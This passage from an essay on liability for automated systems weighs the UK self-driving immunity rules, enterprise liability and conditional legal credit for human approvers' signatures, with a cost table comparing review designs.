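The rule on handoffs is the most useful part for other kinds of approval gate. The car can require the user to take over, but the immunity lasts until a transition period has ended. The user could not become criminally liable just because the system disengaged less than a second before impact, as Tesla's Autopilot reportedly has. A user who takes over and cannot avoid a crash the car had already set in motion also keeps the immunity, unless they then drive worse than a careful and competent driver would have.

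The immunity doesn't cover a user who is drunk or unlicensed, who tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised, or who ignores a demand until the transition period runs out, unless the car then breaches certain requirements of its authorisation. A user who relies on the immunity also has to prove that the feature was on and that no transition period had expired. The evidence will be in the car's data, so a user who could not get the manufacturer's logs might be entitled to immunity but unable to prove it.

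The immunity covers criminal offences and penalty charges, but not compensation. A 2018 statute makes the insurer pay people injured by a self-driving car and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. Together the two laws come closer than any other arrangement here to matching responsibility to control, but there is no evidence yet of how they work. The government plans to implement the 2024 Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

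A manufacturer can easily avoid the whole scheme by selling its system as driver assistance, which leaves the driver responsible, however little there is to do. Rules that take effect in January 2027 should make it harder to do this while marketing the system as though it were self-driving, a practice they restrict, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* explains. The rules would not stop a firm from selling an honestly labelled system that still leads drivers to stop paying attention.

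### Making the enterprise liable

Enterprise liability applies a similar idea to damages. The organisation that runs an activity pays for the harm it causes, and the injured person does not sue the employee. Unlike vicarious liability, enterprise liability does not depend on an employee's fault. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed it for American hospitals in 1994, and David Vladeck suggested in 2014 that the companies behind a self-driving car should share liability as a common enterprise.

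Under a strong version of enterprise liability, the English patient given a dangerous dose of insulin would show that the hospital's dosing process injured her and claim £1 million from the hospital and developer together. Her lawyers would no longer need to portray the doctor who approved the dose as careless. The hospital and developer would divide the cost between themselves, and they are the two organisations best able to change the software and the workload.

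American federal employees already have a weaker form of this protection. Since 1988, people injured by a federal employee's negligence on the job have generally had to sue the government instead of the employee, though they still have to prove negligence. The case for the stronger version rests mainly on an argument about incentives. That version would make organisations pay for some harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and hospitals would pass part of that cost on through their budgets or prices.

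A firm could try to avoid enterprise liability by hiring freelance approvers, or buying review from a small contractor with few assets, and arguing that the fault lies outside its own organisation. A law could address this by defining the enterprise to include anyone who reviews the system's output for pay, and by requiring insurance. Enterprise liability removes the liability sink but leaves much of the moral crumple zone in place, because an employer that pays all the damages can still dismiss the approver.

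### Credit for a signature only where the approver had control

Another approach would keep human sign-off but let a firm use an approver's signature to reduce its own liability only if it proved that the approver had the information, time, skill and authority to refuse. Otherwise, the court would treat the decision as the firm's own. Green would similarly require government agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

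In the incentive model, this rule sets s, the share of the loss that a signature shifts to others, to zero for hollow review.

| Design | Private cost now | Private cost with conditional credit | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow review | $40,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Real review | $86,000 | $86,000 | $110,000 |
| Bounded design | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Hollow review becomes the most expensive choice instead of the cheapest, so the firm picks the bounded design. Courts would not have to identify hollow review every time, because it would cost the firm more than $70,000 on average if they denied credit in more than three out of eight cases.

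Because real review still shifts 80 per cent of its losses, the rule can lead a firm to choose it even when the bounded design has a lower total cost. Suppose the bounded design cost $75,000 to build and run instead of $50,000. Its total cost would be $95,000, less than the $110,000 for real review, but the firm would choose real review, for which it would bear only $86,000. The firm makes this choice whenever the bounded design's K is between $66,000 and $90,000. A court could reduce the distortion by giving only partial credit even for good review.

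Most of the proof would come from records the firm already holds or could easily keep. The system's logs can show what was on the approver's screen and how long each decision took. The firm can plant errors to test how well approvers catch them under working conditions. Authority is harder to prove, but a court could ask how often approvers refused and whether refusals hurt their performance scores. The burden of proof belongs with the firm because an injured patient or a junior employee rarely has access to this evidence.

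Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, and their framework suggests a further limit on the credit. They separate people who check individual outputs from people who monitor the system's performance over time and people who enforce legal or contractual rules. A radiologist reading one scan can catch a missed tumour but cannot discover that the software has gradually worsened since March, or that it misses more tumours in one group of patients, because those faults appear only across many scans. An approval should therefore earn no credit for errors that no approver could have seen.

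Firms could easily manufacture proof. An "approve" button that stays grey for 30 seconds guarantees 30 seconds per case, whether or not the approver reads anything. A training certificate shows only that someone finished a course, and the doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training. Catch rates are harder to fake as long as someone outside the firm chooses the errors, so a court should give them more weight than timers and certificates. Small organisations might not be able to afford such tests, so a professional body could publish safe workloads for them to follow instead.

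Conditional credit would also have to apply to contracts. Otherwise a developer could still shift its losses to a hospital by agreement, and no court would need to consider what the doctor saw. Utah's ban on disclaimers protects Nolla's patients from such terms. Hospitals and small practices that buy software would need similar protection from clauses that make them pay for errors their staff had no real chance to catch.
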